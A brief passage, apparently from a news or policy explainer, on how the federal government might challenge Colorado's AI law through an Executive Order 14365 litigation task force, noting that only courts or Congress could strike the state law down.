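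The federal government could still intervene. Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to create an AI litigation task force, though the task force may be less interested in Colorado's replacement law than in the original. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself; a court would have to strike the law down or Congress would have to override it.
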